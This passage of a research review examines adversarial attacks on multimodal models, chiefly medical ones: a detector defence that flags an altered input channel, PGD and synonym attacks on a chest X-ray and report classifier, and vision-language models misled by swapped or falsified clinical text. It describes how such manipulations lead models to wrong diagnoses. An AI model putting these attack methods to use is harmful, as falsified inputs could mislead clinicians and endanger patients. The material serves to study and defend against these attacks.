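The detector learns from examples that cost nothing to label. For each training example, the training program computes an attack on each channel in turn and records which one it changed. The detector then minimises

−log o(z)ₖ₊₁ − Σ log o(zᵢ*, z₋ᵢ)ᵢ,

where zᵢ* stands for the altered features of channel i and z₋ᵢ for the intact features of the others. The first term is small when the detector recognises intact data, and the second when it identifies the altered channel. The experts learn at the same time to give the right answer for both intact and attacked inputs. The program computes the attacks afresh against the current version of the defended model, so the detector keeps meeting attacks that take it into account. The encoders do not change.

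Because the weights are probabilities, an altered channel still has some influence unless the detector assigns a probability of 100% to the alteration. For the patient from the first section, the altered X-ray has a logit of −6, and the other two channels add up to +2.5. Assume, for simplicity, that the experts output logits and that the detector divides its probability between "X-ray altered" and "all intact". The expert without the X-ray gives +2.5, and the expert that uses all three channels gives −3.5. If the detector assigns a 90% probability to "X-ray altered", the mixture is +1.9, which is a probability of disease of 0.87. The diagnosis flips if the detector's probability falls below 58%. If the attacker could push the X-ray's logit down to −20, the detector's probability would need to be almost 88% to prevent the flip.

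Two comparisons indicate that much of the improvement comes from detecting the altered channel. The gated model was also trained on attacked data but did clearly worse. It multiplies each channel's features by a learned factor and has no separate task of finding the altered channel. When Yang and colleagues replaced the trained detector with a random one, accuracy on attacked kitchen videos dropped to zero, and average precision for cars dropped to between 1.1 and 17.9.

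This explanation fits the sentiment task less well. When the attack hit the sound, accuracy was 74.5% with a random detector and 73.2% with the trained one. The trained detector raised accuracy from 63.0% to 66.1% when the attack hit the text, and from 61.7% to 69.9% when it hit the video. A large part of the gain on this task must therefore have come from retraining the fusion step on attacked data.

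### Why redundant channels are easier to defend

The detector looks for a channel that is inconsistent with the others, so it depends on how much information the channels share. Yang and colleagues trained models on every single channel and every pair to measure whether the channels were redundant (carrying much the same information) or complementary (each adding something the others lack).

| Task | Best single channel | All three channels | Detector correct, unaltered data | Detector correct, attacked data |
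|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (precision for cars) | 92.9 | 93.5 | 96.2% | 93.5–98.2% |
| Sentiment (two-way accuracy) | 75.2% | 79.8% | 94.8% | 86.4–95.3% |
| Kitchen videos (accuracy for actions) | 19.0% | 30.2% | 66.8% | 73.4–88.6% |

For a car, each of the three street channels is good enough alone, and even the weakest scores 87.0. Among the kitchen channels, motion is the best guide to the verb and the video frames are the best guide to the noun, while sound alone gets only 12.1% of actions right. If motion and sound have little in common in a clip, their agreement is only weak evidence about whether the frames are genuine.

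The undefended models failed on street scenes too, so redundancy alone did not protect them. Redundancy made a good defence possible, but the models had to learn to compare the channels.

Clinical inputs are probably more like the kitchen channels in this respect. Developers add laboratory values to a scan hoping to learn something the scan does not show. The more they succeed, the less they can use one channel to check another. A small gain from adding a channel does not prove that the channels carry the same information, because a channel with no information about the disease also adds nothing. Developers can check for redundancy by testing each channel alone, as in the table, but they would need to do so for each disease.

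Complementary channels also limit how well a model can perform when a defence excludes the manipulated input. For example, the intensive-care model of Hooman and colleagues was poor at predicting acute cerebrovascular disease without the notes. If an attacker altered those notes and a perfect detector excluded them, the model would do about as badly. A model trained without notes might do somewhat better, but it would still lack the information they contain.

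False alarms are the other difficulty. On kitchen videos, the detector wrongly flagged a channel as altered in a third of unaltered clips. Average accuracy was still slightly higher with the defence than without it (31.4% against 30.2%), but an average can hide harm to a particular group. If a tumour shows only on the scan, the scan disagrees with the other channels even in an unaltered record, and a detector of this kind might suppress the one channel that is right.

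### Conflicting results on fusion

Other studies disagree about whether fusion itself makes a model more robust. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, attacked models that detect objects using a camera and a laser scanner. The fused models usually withstood attacks on one sensor better than single-sensor models. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) reports that combining sound and video does not always help and can lower performance when the inputs are unreliable. Yang and colleagues found that, on their harder tasks, undefended three-input models did not do significantly better than single-input models under the same attack.

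Studies also conflict on where to combine the channels. Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust than late fusion when neither had trained on attacks. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in a side experiment that treated two to five frames of a video as separate inputs and attacked one of them. With five frames, accuracy under attack was 67.0% for late fusion and 22.5% for early fusion, although the two were about equally accurate on clean video. They attribute this gap to the attacked input in early fusion also distorting the features the model extracts from the clean inputs. However, the frames of one video are unusually redundant, and the two studies used different tasks, so a developer of a clinical model cannot assume that either fusion method is more robust.

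Wrong inputs that nobody has optimised do much less damage. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, gave ten general-purpose models (including Gemini 2.5) a video, a sound and a text about the same subject, such as a barking dog, then replaced one of the three with material about something else. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average, by 19.5 when they replaced the text and by 6.1 when they replaced the video. People could recognise the subject from any one channel in at least 93% of cases, so the text was not simply more informative. These models differ too much from those of Yang and colleagues to compare the drops directly. But swapped inputs cannot stand in for an optimised attack, and tests that use them may make a model look safer than it is.

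In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found dependence on one channel when they tested five published driving models. They simulated blur, motion blur and a lens held in front of the camera, without using the models' gradients. These camera attacks severely degraded the models' performance even at moderate strength, while attacks on the radar had little effect, particularly on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' heavy use of detailed camera features and to the filtering they apply to radar data. They recommend consistency checks between channels for future systems. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes such checks as a general basis for existing defences.

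### How far the evidence for the defence goes

The odd-one-out method assumes that only one channel is false. If a clinician falsifies both the notes and the medication list so that they agree, the unaltered scan becomes the odd one out, and the detector may exclude it. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several channels to future work and note that their method would need extending to handle them. *MMCert* (2024) defends against such attacks by taking many random sub-samples of all the inputs, combining the model's predictions on them and deriving a guarantee that holds for changes up to a certain size. This works because the samples drawn before and after a limited change overlap considerably.

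Yang and colleagues also attacked only digital data, not objects in front of a camera. This is a serious gap for driving, and *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes a camera-only attack that uses an optimised patch against models with a camera and a laser scanner. The gap matters less in hospitals, where an intruder can change the stored file, as the CT-GAN team showed when it intercepted a scan on the network.

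Leaving the encoders unchanged meant retraining only about 3.3% of the model's parameters on street scenes. It also avoids the loss of clean accuracy that often comes with adversarial training, in which the whole model learns from attacked examples. On the sentiment task, full adversarial training scored higher than the odd-one-out method under text attacks (69.9% against 66.1%) but lower on clean data (61.2% against 82.0%). That comparison may overstate the advantage of the odd-one-out method, since a model that does worse on clean data than on attacked data was probably not trained well. However, the unchanged encoders remain as easy to fool as before, so the model can discard an attacked channel but cannot recover what was in it.

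Retraining the encoders also has problems. When Wang and colleagues trained camera-and-laser models on attacks against one channel, robustness to attacks on that channel often fell, and training on image attacks also made the models more vulnerable to laser attacks. Training on attacks against both channels worked much better. Zhang and colleagues trained on all channels at once and added a penalty that is largest for the channels most sensitive to small changes. They report robustness gains of 11% to 22% on three datasets, for attacks on features rather than on real inputs.

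The most important open question is whether a stronger attack would break the odd-one-out method. Besides the main attack, Yang and colleagues tried three others on the kitchen videos: one prepared on a single-channel model, one aimed at a chosen wrong answer and one applied directly to the features. The method kept between 17.5% and 27.7% accuracy. But ten steps of PGD is a short search, and the main attack maximised only the prediction error, with no separate term to make the detector classify all channels as intact. An attacker who pursued both aims might do better, so the method can be said to keep at most 16.8% to 22.1% accuracy under the worst attack within that budget.

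There seems to be no published re-evaluation of the method with such an attack. The closest later work is *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which attacks the fusion step in models that read an image and a text. The attack searches for the few parts of the input that link the two channels and removes them. In the worst case it succeeded every time after removing 1.16% of the input, whereas the PGD attack used for comparison changed 96% of the image. Ordinary adversarial training was not enough to stop the fusion attack. The result shows that an attack can concentrate on a few points, but not that the odd-one-out method would fail, because Yang and colleagues defended different models.

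## A chest X-ray and report classifier under attack

The most direct medical evidence on single-channel attacks comes from an experiment in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that read a patient's chest X-rays together with the written report, altering only the images and then only the text. They compared three ways of combining the two channels and concluded that combining channels makes a model more robust. Their results support this for attacks on the images, but much less clearly for attacks on the text.

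### The data, the models and the attacks

The data come from a public Indiana University collection. Each of the 3,999 entries has a frontal X-ray, a side view and a radiologist's report, and the task is to classify the patient as normal or abnormal. About 36% of the entries are normal. The researchers trained their models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, about 800 cases.

A pretrained image network, SE-ResNet-154, turns each X-ray into 2,048 features. Bio_ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital records, turns the text into another 768. The three models combine the channels as follows:

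- **Early fusion** joins all 4,864 features and passes them to a single linear layer. The researchers trained the encoders and this layer together.
- **Late fusion** uses an image classifier and a text classifier, trained separately and then frozen. Each produces two scores, one for normal and one for abnormal, and a small trained layer turns these four scores into the final prediction.
- **Ensemble fusion** adds the logits of the image and text classifiers without any further training, so both count equally.

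The image attacks were FGSM and ten-step PGD, with budgets of 8/255 (about 0.03) and 0.2. The X-rays looked unchanged at the smaller budget and visibly noisy at the larger one. The text attacks replaced words with synonyms or deleted half the words. The researchers tried replacing 20% and 40% of the words but did not specify in their results table which rate it shows.

Many of the synonyms were absurd. One altered report contains "cold-shoulder megacardia", presumably from "slight cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart), and in another the lungs "are authorize" instead of "are clear". A doctor would notice these changes immediately, unlike the small image perturbation, so the damage from the two attacks cannot be compared directly.

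The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last column shows how the classifier for the attacked channel did on its own.

| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble fusion | Attacked channel alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.94 | 93.73 | 91.88 | not given |
| Images, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 93.65 | 93.32 | 84.45 | 49.28 |
| Images, PGD, ε = 0.03 | 90.54 | 92.25 | 14.65 | 0.0 |
| Images, FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 83.48 | 79.05 | 48 | 0.0 |
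| Images, PGD, ε = 0.2 | 18.67 | 83.51 | 3.97 | 0.0 |
| Text, synonyms | 49.6 | 33.04 | 57.22 | 37.32 |
| Text, half the words deleted | 79.94 | 79.68 | 80.66 | 81.08 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03, and synonyms | 12.54 | 31.34 | 0.7 | not applicable |
| PGD, ε = 0.03, and half the words deleted | 46.56 | 48.05 | 9.86 | not applicable |

Some of the higher scores, those near 80, may reflect little ability to tell abnormal patients from normal ones. If abnormal is the positive class, as seems likely, a model that called every patient abnormal would score about 78, because 64% of the patients are abnormal.

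### The case that multimodality helps

The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion is the PGD attack at ε = 0.03, which reduced the image classifier's score to zero but lowered late fusion's by only 1.5 points and early fusion's by 4.4. With about 800 test cases, the 1.5-point drop could be chance. A developer who had only an X-ray classifier could add the report and get a model whose score barely drops under this attack instead of falling to zero.

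The result also does not depend on a special defence. The researchers trained both models on unaltered data only, and the late-fusion layer is about as simple as a trained fusion step can be. Late fusion still scored 83.51 at the larger budget, when the noise was clearly visible. Mozhegova and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, by Yang's group and by Yu and colleagues, in which ordinary fusion gave little protection, but their own results show that it can give a lot, at least for some combinations of channels.

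However, ensemble fusion is also multimodal, and its score fell to 14.65 under the same attack. It adds the channels' logits, so one altered channel can outweigh an intact one, as in the example in the first section. The protection from a second channel therefore depended on how much influence the fusion step left to the attacked one.

### Robustness gained by ignoring a channel

When PGD at ε = 0.03 was applied to the images, late fusion did best, followed by early fusion and then ensemble fusion. Synonym replacement in the text reversed this order. Under that attack, late fusion scored 33.04, below the 37.32 of the text classifier alone, even though its X-rays were intact.

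Late fusion probably survives the image attack because it relies mainly on the text, which would also explain its weakness against the text attack. This is an inference from the scores, since the paper does not report the weights of the final layer. Mozhegova and colleagues come close to this explanation when they suggest that late fusion does better because it weights the two predictions. They also note that the image model performed poorly alone and that the fused model benefited from a strong text model.

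The comparison with ensemble fusion supports the explanation. The paper describes both models as using the same kind of separately trained image and text classifiers. The classifiers appear to be identical and, if so, the models differ only in the final step, which determines how much influence each channel has. With equal influence, the result was 14.65 under the image attack and 57.22 under the text attack. With learned influence, it was 92.25 under the image attack and 33.04 under the text attack.

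The combined attacks only partly support the idea that late fusion hardly uses the images. When the text already contained false synonyms, adding the PGD attack on the images lowered late fusion's score by just 1.7 points. But when half of the words were missing, the same image attack lowered its score from 79.68 to 48.05, so late fusion must use the images to some extent. It seems that intact text usually outweighs the images, and that they matter once the text gives a weaker signal.

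A simplified example, in which all the numbers are assumed, shows how fixed weights can produce this pattern. Suppose a patient's correct label is abnormal and positive logits favour that label. The X-ray gives +2 when intact and −10 when attacked. The text gives +4 when intact, +1 with half its words deleted and −1.5 with false synonyms. Ensemble fusion adds the two logits, while late fusion multiplies the image logit by 0.2 before adding it.

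| State of the inputs | Ensemble fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | +6 | +4.4 |
| Image attacked | −6 | +2 |
| Synonyms in the text | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Half the words deleted | +3 | +1.4 |
| Half the words deleted and image attacked | −9 | −1 |

Late fusion classifies correctly when only the image is manipulated but incorrectly when the text is manipulated. The reverse is true of ensemble fusion. Late fusion also fails on a manipulated image if the text is incomplete.

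There may be a second reason why late fusion resists image attacks. The paper does not specify whether the final layer receives logits or probabilities. If it receives probabilities, the image classifier's influence is capped, as in the averaging example in the first section. This cap could explain why late fusion kept 83.51 under PGD at ε = 0.2 while early fusion, which has no such cap, fell to 18.67. The cap would not change the conclusion about the text, because the final layer still gave the wrong answer when the text was false.

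Two other readings, that the channels corrected each other and that the X-rays did harm, fit the results less well. If the channels had corrected each other, late fusion should have beaten the text classifier under the synonym attack, but it scored 33.04 to the text classifier's 37.32. That small gap does not show that the X-rays did harm. When the researchers added an FGSM attack on the images to the synonym attack, late fusion's score rose to 42.78, which suggests that scores under the synonym attack can vary by several points for reasons unrelated to robustness.

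The other possible explanation is that the PGD attack on late fusion was weak, though the transfer tests discussed below suggest that this is not the main one. At ε = 0.2, one step of FGSM did more damage to late fusion than ten steps of PGD (79.05 against 83.51), so a better search might also push late fusion below 92.25 at the smaller budget.

A model that read only the report would be immune to attacks on the X-ray, but that immunity would not be a benefit of multimodality. Robustness to an attack on one channel therefore means little unless one also knows how much that channel contributes. The paper gives no score for the text classifier on unaltered data, so readers cannot tell how much the X-rays add to late fusion. The final layer has only eight weights, and publishing them would largely show how much it relies on the text. A developer could also replace each X-ray with another patient's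 and count how many predictions change.

### The report already contains the answer

The reliance on text is not surprising, because the text includes the radiologist's interpretation of the X-ray. The researchers joined the indication, findings and impression from each report. The referring clinician writes the indication, which is the reason for the examination, beforehand. The radiologist writes the findings and the impression after looking at the X-ray, and the impression is in effect the conclusion. A classifier that reads "no acute pulmonary disease" can recognise a patient as probably normal without interpreting an image.

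The labels probably come from the same text. In *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*, Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues describe how two annotators coded the Indiana collection from the findings and impression of 3,955 reports. The annotators gave more weight to the impression and marked 2,314 reports as abnormal. Others who use the collection derive their labels from this coding. In *RTEX*, for example, an examination is abnormal if the coders gave it at least one abnormality tag. Mozhegova and colleagues do not say where their labels came from. They may have used a different rule, since their share of normal cases is lower than in the original coding (36% against 41%).

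Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, measured how much this kind of overlap matters. They used 15,000 examinations from another collection, with labels that software had extracted from the findings and impression. They compared models with different inputs but did not attack any of the models.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One X-ray | 0.643 |
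| Two X-rays | 0.694 |
| Indication | 0.749 |
| Two X-rays and indication | 0.780 |
| Findings and impression | 0.979 |
| Two X-rays, findings and impression | 0.953 |

Adding X-rays to the findings and impression made the model worse. The text alone still reached 0.973 after the names of the target conditions and their synonyms were deleted, so the remaining words still largely revealed the conditions. The image encoder had not been trained on X-rays, so better image models would narrow the gap. But a fusion step trained on data like these is likely to give the images little weight, which will make the model look robust when someone attacks the images.

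The overlap also makes the attack scenario unusual, because the image has to change after the radiologist has written the report or in a way the radiologist cannot see. If an intruder adds a convincing tumour before the radiologist reads the scan, which the CT-GAN experiment showed is possible, the report will probably describe the tumour too. Both channels would then be false, although the intruder changed only one. Once a correct report exists, there is also less need for a model to decide whether the X-ray is normal.

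A more useful test would limit the model's text input to the indication. *Indication as Prior Knowledge for Multimodal Disease Classification in Chest Radiographs* (Jacenków, O'Neil and Tsaftaris, 2022) describes such a classifier. Its average AUROC was 87.8 out of 100, compared with 84.4 for the best earlier model that used images alone. The indication adds information but cannot replace the image. An attack on the X-ray would therefore probably do more harm to this model than to the late-fusion model in the Indiana experiment, although nobody seems to have tried it.

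The experiment also used only one dataset and one binary classification task, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. None of the models had a defence, so the results do not show how a model that weights its channels by reliability, or excludes suspicious ones, would perform against an attacker who knows about that defence.

### Attacks carried over from one model to another

Mozhegova and colleagues also tested black-box attacks. They altered images with PGD to attack one fusion model, then gave these images, with intact text, to the other two. This produced twelve results, six for each budget. In ten of them the score stayed between 92.25 and 94.86, and the researchers concluded that attacks on early and late fusion do not transfer well.

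Both exceptions involve late and ensemble fusion at ε = 0.2. Images made to attack ensemble fusion lowered late fusion to 82.78, and images made to attack late fusion lowered ensemble fusion to 0, below the 3.97 from attacking ensemble fusion directly. An attack through a substitute model can therefore be as harmful as one with full access to the target, at least when the two models share the same components. Early fusion was probably safer because its encoders were trained together with the final layer and so differ from those in the other two models.

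The transfer results also help explain why late fusion withstands the attack. At ε = 0.03, the images made against ensemble fusion cut that model's score to 14.65 with the text intact, so they must have shifted the image classifier's logit enough to outweigh the text. Late fusion still scored 92.25 on the same images. If it uses the same image classifier, a badly wrong image prediction hardly affected it. This is stronger evidence that late fusion relies on text than the direct attack provides, because it does not depend on how well PGD works against late fusion.

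Ensemble fusion scored 94.86 on images made against late fusion at ε = 0.03, higher than its 91.88 on unaltered images, but it scored zero at the larger budget. The rise is hard to explain, and the paper does not comment on it. The tables may come from different training runs, which would weaken the argument from shared classifiers.

### Related tests, and X-rays combined with patient data

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) also tests attacks on text, images and both, against a medical system that retrieves reference material before it answers. But its image attack creates synthetic X-rays that rank highly for many prompts, so it targets the material the system retrieves rather than one channel of a patient's record.

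There also seems to be no published test of an optimised single-channel attack on a model that combines X-rays with laboratory values or time series. The closest work is *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which tested a model that predicts an enlarged heart from an X-ray, an electrocardiogram and laboratory values. It degraded one channel at a time, but the damage was random rather than chosen to cause a wrong prediction.

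In *Towards Precision Healthcare*, Rasekh, Heidari and colleagues (2024) added random noise to both the X-rays and the hourly measurements of intensive-care patients. Their model predicts which of 25 conditions a patient has. When trained on clean data, it had an AUROC of 0.761 with noise in 10% of the pixels and time steps, and 0.689 with noise in 60%. These results are weak evidence about the X-ray channel, because only 2,166 of the 11,914 test samples included an X-ray.

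In models of this kind, the patient data may play the role that the report played in the Indiana experiment. Rasekh and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.759 for the time series alone, 0.670 for the X-ray alone and 0.765 for both with attention-based fusion. In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, the MedFuse network reached 0.760 with record data, 0.615 with X-rays and 0.819 with both. A fusion step trained on such inputs might learn to depend mostly on the record. It could then do well when only the X-ray is attacked and badly when the laboratory values are.

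A weak channel can still do harm. The image classifier in the Indiana experiment was the weaker of the two, but ensemble fusion let it overturn the correct answer for most patients. A developer would therefore have to attack the X-ray, the laboratory values and the time series separately, and compare each result with the model's performance without that channel.

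## Vision-language models given misleading clinical text

A vision-language model is a large language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in words. GPT-5 and Gemini are general-purpose examples, while MedGemma is adapted to medicine. These models can read an X-ray together with the rest of the patient's record, without a fusion step trained for that purpose. The survey *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* by Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) notes that they often rely heavily on text and neglect the image, much like the X-ray and report classifier in the previous section.

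Most of the evidence in this section is medical, but the researchers swapped or rewrote the inputs rather than optimising them against the model.

### X-rays paired with another patient's text

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested eight models on 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. Half of the cases were normal, and the others each had exactly one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The models had to classify each case as normal or abnormal.

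The researchers then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. They also tested the models on each channel alone. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | Both intact | Text swapped | X-ray swapped | Text only | X-ray only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
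| Qwen-2 VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| MedGemma | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.81 | not given |

With swapped text, all eight models scored between 0.17 and 0.34. If the false text had only made their answers random, they would have scored about 0.5, so they must have been following it. Medical training helped MedGemma only slightly.

Restrepo and colleagues also report the negative flip rate, which counts predictions that were right before a change and wrong after it. It ranged from 0.313 to 0.660 for swapped text and from 0.020 to 0.155 for swapped X-rays. The paper's formula divides the number of flips by the number of predictions that were right at first, but the reported values don't fit this formula. With swapped text, Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from about 830 of 1,000 to 170, so at least 660 flipped. Dividing 660 by 830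 gives 0.80, while dividing it by 1,000 gives the reported 0.66.

In an earlier study, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), the same group used all cases as the denominator, and it probably did so again here. GPT-5's reported rate of 0.619 is a little too low even with that denominator, perhaps because its answers varied between runs. For both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the accuracies suggest that swapped text overturned about four fifths of correct answers. The paper's summary, "between roughly one-third and two-thirds", understates this.

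Irrelevant history did much less harm. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the current X-ray and text intact and added up to five invented reports of earlier examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. If the current X-ray was abnormal, the invented reports were all normal, and vice versa. With five reports, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84 for GPT-5 and from 0.86 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell more for weaker models, from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5.

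One of the five invented reports was not really irrelevant, since it described an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. A doctor might take such a report into account too. The strongest models therefore mostly follow the text that belongs to the current examination, rather than just any text.

### What the swaps show

Both swaps give the model an X-ray from one class and a text from the other, and only the scoring differs. The correct answer is the one that fits the X-ray after a text swap and the one that fits the text after an image swap. The two scores should therefore add up to about 1, and they do for every model in the table. GPT-5's 0.82 with a swapped X-ray and its 0.18 with swapped text both show that it usually gave the answer that fit the text.

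A program that read only the text, and was right 83% of the time, would score 0.83 after an image swap and about 0.17 after a text swap. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored within 0.01 of these values. They can interpret X-rays to some extent, since they scored 0.67 and 0.68 from the image alone, but they seem to hardly use this ability when text is present.

Following the text may be a reasonable policy for the benchmark. Suppose that each channel gives only a yes or no and that their errors are independent. A text that is right 83% of the time gives odds of 4.9 to 1, and an X-ray reading that is right 67% of the time gives odds of 2 to 1. When they disagree, the odds favour the text by about 2.4 to 1, so the best policy is to follow the text in every conflict. This gives an accuracy of 83% on intact cases, the same as the text alone. Following the text would remain the more accurate policy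 until swapped texts made up about a quarter of the total.

The calculation leaves out degrees of confidence. A better model would follow the X-ray when the image is clear and the text is vague. The calculation also concerns average accuracy, which doesn't measure the risk to a patient whose report someone has deliberately falsified.

The MIMIC-CXR labels also favour the text, because software extracts them from the radiologists' reports. If a report is mistaken, its label usually contains the same mistake. Restrepo and colleagues nevertheless argue that the X-ray should take precedence when it conflicts with the report, because the X-ray is the primary evidence and the report only interprets it.

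The paper does not make clear which text the models received. It describes the text as a report with findings and interpretation in one place and as the "clinical indication/history" in another. The 2025 study put radiology reports into the prompt, which suggests that the new one did too. But a strong model given the report from which the label was taken should be right more than 83% of the time, unless many reports were inconclusive.

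Letting an indication overrule the X-ray is more worrying than deferring to a full report. The report comes from a radiologist, who reads X-rays better than the model does, while the indication is often only a suspicion.

Swapping also doesn't measure the worst case. For text it may come close, because few answers were still correct after the swap, though an attacker who could choose or write the false report would probably do more harm than one who picked it at random. For images it is a much weaker guide, because an X-ray optimised to mislead the model could do more harm than a swapped one. Swapping reports requires no technical skill, and a report filed under the wrong patient would have the same effect. None of these tests included text with hidden instructions to the model, which is a different attack.

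### When no report gives the answer

Swapping the X-ray harms performance far more when the model has no report. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR X-rays without supplying a report. Most of the questions were about whether a particular finding was present. They replaced each X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same.

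Four systems, including one that reads only images, clearly used the image. They changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label. Some of these changes were due to instability, since they also changed 18% to 26% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the same label. A negative flip rate is hard to interpret without this control because it counts every correct answer that becomes wrong, whatever the cause.

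Both studies tested MedGemma 1.5. Without a report, the model changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, and 23.9% when the replacement had the same label. In the experiment by Restrepo and colleagues, which supplied text, swapping the X-ray lowered its accuracy only from 0.79 to 0.74. The studies used different questions and cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the model's apparent robustness to a false X-ray seems to depend on whether accompanying text supplies the answer.

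Even then, not all models' answers depend on the image. One medical model, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question. A language model that received no image scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, better than two of the vision-language models. On 200 balanced cases, the systems scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 82% and 86%. Relying on a report makes sense for a model that reads X-rays this poorly, but such a model can do little to detect a false report.

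### Five sources of misleading context

A test that holds the X-ray fixed can show which kinds of added information mislead a model most. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, built such a test from 240 MIMIC-CXR cases. The model first sees only the X-ray and chooses one of 12 findings. It then sees the same X-ray with one extra piece of context:

- the clinical indication
- an earlier report
- a preliminary note about the current X-ray
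- an earlier X-ray
- an arrow drawn on the current X-ray

The texts, earlier X-rays, and arrows each come in a reliable and a misleading version. A radiologist created the misleading texts by rewriting the originals to point to a particular false finding while keeping details such as location and severity. The misleading earlier X-ray came from another patient who had the false finding, and the misleading arrow pointed away from the real finding.

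The radiologist also confirmed the true finding on each X-ray and overruled the original label in 26 of the 240 cases. This check makes it harder to defend a model that follows the text by arguing that the label came from the text.

Lee and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their main measure is the negative flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The table gives averages across the models.

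| Added context | Correct answers lost, reliable version | Correct answers lost, misleading version | Share of misled answers that match the false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

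Misleading text usually led the models to the false finding it suggested. Misleading images and arrows also caused many errors, but these were spread over other findings. An attacker who wants a particular false diagnosis would therefore do better to alter the text. However, Lee and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognise the false finding in the other patient's X-ray, and they point out that the visual cues may simply have been less specific.

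The models also lost many correct answers when given reliable context, so the figures for misleading context overstate its effect. The loss was only 14 percentage points greater with the false indication than with the true one. For the earlier X-ray, the difference was less than 7 points. The 65-point gap for the preliminary note is also exaggerated, because the reliable note came from the report on the current X-ray and practically revealed the answer.

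Much of this instability probably comes from guessing. From the X-ray alone, the models were right in only 8.3% to 35.8% of cases, and guessing among 12 findings would give 8.3%. Llama 3.2 had only 20 correct answers before the misleading text was added, and some of those were surely lucky guesses. The direction of the errors is better evidence of the text's influence than the number of flips, because guessing cannot explain why so many errors match the false finding in the text.

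GPT-5.5 showed both problems. It identified the finding in 30.4% of cases from the X-ray alone, 70.8% with the true note and 10.8% with the false one.

*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) reports a similar pattern for older models, including GPT-4, on 1,014 medical cases. The models' accuracy rose with the amount of informative text, but people's accuracy did not. Even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis sharply reduced the models' accuracy on cases they could answer from the image alone. This weakens the argument that following the text is reasonable, since a mild suggestion is poor evidence and shouldn't overrule a correct reading of the image.

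### Warnings and stepwise reasoning

Restrepo and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, instructing the model to give the X-ray priority over the text, and it made no meaningful difference. Lee and colleagues got the same result with GPT-5.5, but a more specific instruction to prefer the image when it conflicts with the context worked better.

They tested both instructions on the 73 cases that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly from the X-ray alone. The table shows how often it then gave a wrong answer.

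| Instruction | With a false earlier report | With a false preliminary note |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| The image is the primary evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Prefer the image if the context disagrees | 37.0% | 41.1% |

The warning about conflicts nearly halved the errors caused by the false note, though two in five answers were still wrong. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with reliable context, so the warning may have helped the model recognise conflicts, or it may have made the model rely less on all text, including text that would have corrected a poor reading of the X-ray. GPT-5.5 read the X-rays correctly in fewer than a third of all cases, so ignoring the text could do more harm than good.

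Another idea is to make the model reason before it answers. *When Prompts Mislead* (Park and Park, 2026) tested this with FundusExpert-1B, a small model for photographs of the retina. The model had to classify 100 photographs, 50 showing bleeding and 50 showing drusen, which are yellow deposits.

The researchers drew an outline around the abnormality, using a commercial detection system, and added a sentence that named one of the two findings as likely. Accuracy changed as follows:

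| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 58% |
| With outline | 75% |
| With outline and true statement | 85% |
| With outline and false statement | 46% |
| With outline, false statement and stepwise reasoning | 36% |

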